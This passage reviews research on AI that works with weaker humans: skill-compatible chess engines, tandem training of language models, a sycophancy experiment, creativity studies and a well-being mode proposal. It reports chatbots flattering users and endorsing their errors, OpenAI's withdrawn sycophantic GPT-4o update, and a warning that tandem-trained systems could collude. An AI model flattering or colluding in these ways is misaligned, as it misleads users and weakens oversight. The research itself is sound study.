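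McIlroy-Young and colleagues mostly raise questions rather than propose rules. They do not say when consent should be compulsory or who should be liable for what a model does, and they discuss deception only briefly because it is already common. Tang and colleagues later judged Maia-2 to be low-risk, partly because its data combine nearly a billion games. That argument holds for a model of players in general, but the concerns McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise mean it does not extend to a model of one person.

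### Winning with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used Maia to study cooperation. A brilliant move can be useless to a weaker partner who has to continue from the resulting position. In the main game, each team had a strong "senior" and a weak "junior". A coin flip before each move decided which of them played it, and they could not consult each other. Both juniors were the version of Maia for players rated 1100, and the opposing team's senior was Leela, which played at a strength of about 3050.

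The researchers built three seniors. One was Maia itself with a search of future moves added. Another was Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams. The third, called the expector, needed no training. It considered the four possible results of the next two coin flips, used models of the other players to simulate what would follow, and chose the move m with the highest average chance of winning:

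m* = argmax_m (1/4) · Σ_s w(m, s)

Here s is one of the four results and w(m, s) is the team's chance of winning after that result. With draws counted as half a win, the expector's team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, the Maia-based senior's 56.5% and the retrained Leela's 55.0%. Greater strength cannot explain their success, because all three lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess, scoring 14.0%, 0.5% and 12.5%. Similarity to the junior is not enough either, since a team with plain Maia as its senior scored only 7.5%.

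All three also beat Leela in another game, "hand and brain", scoring between 55% and 60%. In this game, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses the move. Anderson later used a similar pairing of strong and weak partners to train language models, a method called tandem training.

These experiments used programs as partners, so they do not show that people would benefit. Some evidence suggests that the approach works for different playing styles. When the juniors were models of 23 individual Lichess players, the expector scored a median of 53.3%, even though it planned with a general Maia model instead of the individual's own. But when a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength replaced Maia as the junior, the expector and the retrained Leela each scored only 44%, so a senior apparently has to suit its partner's habits as well as its level.

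Some of the gain also came from exploiting the other team's junior. Hamade and colleagues tested one version of the expector that could only set traps for the opposing junior and another that only tried to help its own partner. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57.0%, so the same model of a weak player was useful for both purposes.

A model's success at imitating human moves is not evidence that it is safe or has good values, because a system can use accurate predictions against people. Chess records also reveal little about what people value, because the rules give both players the same aim. The records cannot show how a system would act when people's interests conflict, or whether it would let people correct it.

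## Experiments and proposals on language models

### Training a strong model with a weaker partner

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever a program finds its final answer correct, whether or not anyone else can follow the reasoning. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of reasoning that became hard to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, mixed languages, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used its own algebraic shorthand to plan moves in a set of puzzle games.

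West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, proposed a remedy that Hamade and colleagues had first tried in chess. West and colleagues count a partial solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over for a while without ruining the result, a property they call handoff robustness. Training rewards this property directly by having a stronger "senior" model and a weaker "junior" write each answer together. As in the chess experiments, a coin flip decides which model goes next, here at the start of each word. Both models see the problem and everything written so far. A program checks the finished answer, and training adjusts only the senior's weights to make successful joint answers more likely. If the senior writes something the junior cannot continue, the pair will probably fail and receive no reward.

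West and colleagues tested tandem training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with versions of Meta's Llama 2. The senior had learned from the set's worked solutions, which put calculations in double angle brackets. The junior was a general chat model that does not use this notation. Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets, and within 20 updates none did. By then its accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. When the researchers trained the senior alone, the brackets stayed in 99% of answers, so the junior's participation caused the change. Accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the simple learning algorithm caused most of the loss. With juniors that worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 80 updates.

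The senior may have changed simply by copying the junior, because training in the main experiments also made it more likely to produce the junior's words from successful answers. The brackets still disappeared when the researchers gave those words less weight, which makes copying a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Notation and choice of language are surface features, and a solution can be hard to follow even when both are familiar.

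### Keeping the gains when a partner takes over

Jiao and colleagues removed the copying by training the senior only on its own words. They used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The senior and the junior started out identical, so the difference in ability developed during training.

For each problem, the pair writes eight answers, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage A of an answer measures how it did compared with the other seven:

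A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If only two of the eight are correct, those two get a large positive advantage and the other six a small negative one. Leaving aside some technical safeguards, training minimises the average of:

−Σ A · log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the problem, y_t is the t-th token of the answer, and p is the probability the senior assigns to that token. The sum covers only the tokens the senior wrote, though the junior's tokens also affect the reward.

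The timing of the coin flips matters because, if control could pass only between sentences, the senior could keep it by never finishing a sentence. Formulas contain few word breaks, so the researchers also forced a new flip after 32 tokens without a word break.

To test the result, they had the two models take turns writing steps of the reasoning, switching at every blank line. Each score below is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four collections of problems.

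| Training method | Senior alone | Senior with junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for departing from the junior | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% |

The senior lost little or none of its own ability in tandem training, and its score then barely fell when the junior was added. The penalty had a similar result, but only because it made the senior worse. The last column slightly overstates the benefit of tandem training, because a senior that scores lower alone has less to lose. The tandem pair kept 98.5% of the ordinary senior's solo score. The 2.3-point gain in joint performance was unlikely to be due to chance in a one-sided test on matched problems (p = 0.01), but that test left out the largest of the four collections, which holds more than half of the problems.

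The tandem senior's text was also easier for the junior to predict. The junior's average −log p per token was 0.118 on the tandem senior's text and 0.129 on the ordinary senior's. Ordinary training added headings and bold labels and made linking phrases such as "This gives" rarer than in the junior's own text, while tandem training kept those phrases about as common as in the junior's text.

Jiao and colleagues caution that success under handoffs does not prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The junior may use part of it, correct mistakes or work out some steps independently, and the senior may repair the junior's errors afterwards. The junior was also an earlier version of the senior, so the two were unusually compatible. Neither study tested a human partner. In chess, Maia can stand in for a person of a given rating, but Jiao and colleagues note that nobody has comparably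 accurate models of people at different skill levels for general language tasks.

West and colleagues argue that tandem training could aid oversight because weaker systems and people could more easily audit reasoning they can continue. They also warn that the ability to produce such reasoning could help AI systems collude or make harmful reasoning more persuasive.

### Chatbots that agree with beginners

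In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The researchers balanced the order of the chatbots and their pairing with the programs across the group.

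Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model, which had the solutions, listed the student's likely misconceptions and passed the list to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot also had instructions to support the student's beliefs whether or not they were right.

The researchers tested the repaired programs on new data, scoring an unchanged program as 0% and a fully repaired one as 100%. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). This is a fairly large effect, about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the differences between each student's two scores, but individual results varied widely.

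Students asked the two chatbots mistaken questions about equally often and relied on their advice to a similar degree, but they spent significantly more time following unhelpful suggestions with the sycophantic chatbot. One student received irrelevant code in answer to a mistaken question, spent several more turns trying to make it run and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Between tests taken before and after each session, students' confidence in their beliefs shifted towards the right answers with the less sycophantic chatbot, but not with the other. The number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably.

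When interviewers asked about differences between the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students (71%) mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Five of those 17 noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they reported getting more alternative ideas and making more progress with the less sycophantic one. Some attributed the differences between sessions to the questions they had asked.

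The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that ordinary chatbots do. One chatbot was instructed to endorse errors, and the other was given a list of the errors to correct, which an ordinary assistant would not have. Bo and colleagues also told students to begin with their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with. The experiment shows that sycophancy can ruin a beginner's work without the beginner noticing. It does not measure how often this happens in normal use, and because every group had a chatbot, it cannot show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

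### Creative thinking after the help stops

Good advice can also do harm if people do worse once it stops. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, drew on a sports comparison by Hofman and two others. In that comparison, AI can work like steroids, which improve performance now but may do damage later; like running shoes, which help without lasting harm; or like a coach, who improves the athlete's own ability. Kumar and colleagues ran two preregistered randomized experiments to test whether a language model could act as a coach.

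In one experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects like a tyre or a bottle. For three rounds, they saw ideas from GPT-4o, strategies for finding ideas, or nothing. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute and did a final round without help. In that round, people who had seen strategies had less original ideas than people who had never received help (p = 0.009), and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen GPT-4o's ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never received help.

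In the other experiment, 640 participants looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave one group the answers and another group related words as hints, while the rest worked alone. The group with the answers did best while it had them. On two later problems without help, the group that had received hints was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the group that had always worked alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group that had received answers showed no significant loss.

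These results contradict the expectation that guidance teaches people and answers make them lazy. However, the direct comparison between those groups was inconclusive (p = 0.064), so the results do not show that guidance is worse than answers. Only guidance had a clear after-effect, so the results also do not support a general claim that using AI damages creativity.

The "coach" was also a poor version of a coach, because it showed a fixed text that took time to read, could not respond to the person and gave no feedback on whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues mention fatigue as another possible cause. Each experiment lasted 10 to 12 minutes, so neither can show the effects of months of use.

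### Training on what people prefer

Part of the reason chatbots flatter people lies in how companies train them. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its replies and choose the better one. In a common version of the method, a second model learns to give each reply a score r, so that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

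This has the same form as the Elo formula in chess, with replies in place of players. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The method works well when people can judge a reply immediately, for example by running the code in it. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, those replies score higher and the model learns to produce more of them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for weakening the one that had limited sycophancy.

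In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that such training is unsuitable for advice about people's lives. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, and the person will probably like it. Over several weeks, such replies can keep the person from facing the truth, but ratings of single replies don't capture that effect. *Position* cites research in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice without their well-being improving, and other research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. It also cites press accounts of people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Those accounts describe serious harm but cannot show how common it is or whether the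 chatbot caused it.

### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would also choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could always overrule it.

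The authors describe three ways to train such a mode. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Another, which takes more, is to train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards during the conversation. The one that takes the most is to compare whole conversations by their later results, such as whether the person regretted a decision. The authors have not trained or tested such a model, so the proposal rests on argument and other studies.

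One objection is that the mode would be paternalistic, because someone has to decide what is good for the user. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be free to leave. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, support a similar aim but warn against hidden values and against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximize. They want users and communities to decide what the system pursues. Choosing a "coach" gives a user only part of that control if the company still decides which outcomes count as success.

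Making the mode optional also weakens it. Most students in the sycophancy experiment did not recognize the problem, and people with delusions are even less likely to switch on a mode that challenges them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant could watch for signs of trouble and offer to change roles, but they propose this as a feature of the well-being mode, so it would not reach people who stay with the default. A mandatory mode would reach them, but it would remove the free choice that the reply to the charge of paternalism depends on.

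Privacy is a related difficulty, because a company has to ask people about their lives days or weeks later to learn how its advice turned out. Anderson and colleagues would make these follow-ups voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already optimize for unaudited measures such as engagement, which also affect people's lives. This is a good argument against current practice, but it does not show that the alternative would need little data, since an assistant that looks for growing distress, lost sleep or dependence over many conversations has to process very personal information.

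The paper suggests measuring outcomes with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and sensibly proposes using follow-ups to evaluate models before using them for training. Many things besides a chatbot affect someone's life in a given month, so companies would need randomized comparisons to detect its influence. People who answer follow-ups may also differ from those who don't. Training on the answers is also risky, because a model rewarded for low regret could learn to talk people out of regretting bad decisions. The creativity experiments are a reason to test the coach role especially carefully, since guidance that sounded educational left people doing worse on their own.

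Anderson is pursuing these questions through Florea AI, a three-year project that he leads with Vold and Louis Tay, a psychologist at Purdue University. The Templeton Foundation is funding it with US$3.6 million, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. The project aims to develop methods for designing psychologically beneficial AI systems and measuring how conversations with them affect people. In July 2026, Vold convened a workshop at the University of Toronto, where researchers discussed the well-being proposal.

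### Teaching values from the start

The well-being proposal mainly concerns the later stages of training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), a short essay whose co-authors include Anderson and West, calls for changes much earlier. It argues that models acquire most of their abilities and habits while learning to predict huge amounts of text, so values added afterwards are superficial and easy to get around.

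Under "model raising", existing language models would rewrite a new model's training text as the experiences of a single "I". *Moby Dick*, for example, would become an account by someone reading it. Other texts would become conversations with teachers or relatives, and the material would progress from simple to difficult. The expected result is a model whose values are hard to separate from its knowledge and skills.

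They offer no experiment to support this. They acknowledge that someone must choose the values and that companies may prefer a base model they can adapt to any purpose. If the method did make values hard to remove, it would also make mistaken values hard to correct, and the models that rewrite the text could pass on such mistakes.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) object that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values a model has absorbed. They propose adding explicit, ranked rules, such as protecting life before telling the truth, and a program that compares possible actions against them. This makes the rules visible, but the program still depends on a correct description of the situation. For example, a rule against manipulation will not stop a manipulative reply if the system fails to recognize it as manipulative.

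### Statements on AI risk and policy

In the model-raising essay, Aydin and colleagues also compare current AI systems to early nuclear reactors, which relied on added safety devices to control an unsafe design, and write that "we shouldn't wait for AI's 'Chernobyl moment.'" They conclude that developers should build safety into training from the beginning. They do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or call for a pause in development.

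Anderson and colleagues ask companies that market a well-being mode to disclose what they optimized it for and how they evaluate it. They also want companies to repeat the evaluations after major updates and publish whether the model has become more likely to agree with users. They do not say whether governments should enforce these demands. Anderson co-wrote both texts, and neither makes clear what he thinks about regulating the most powerful AI systems or pausing their development.
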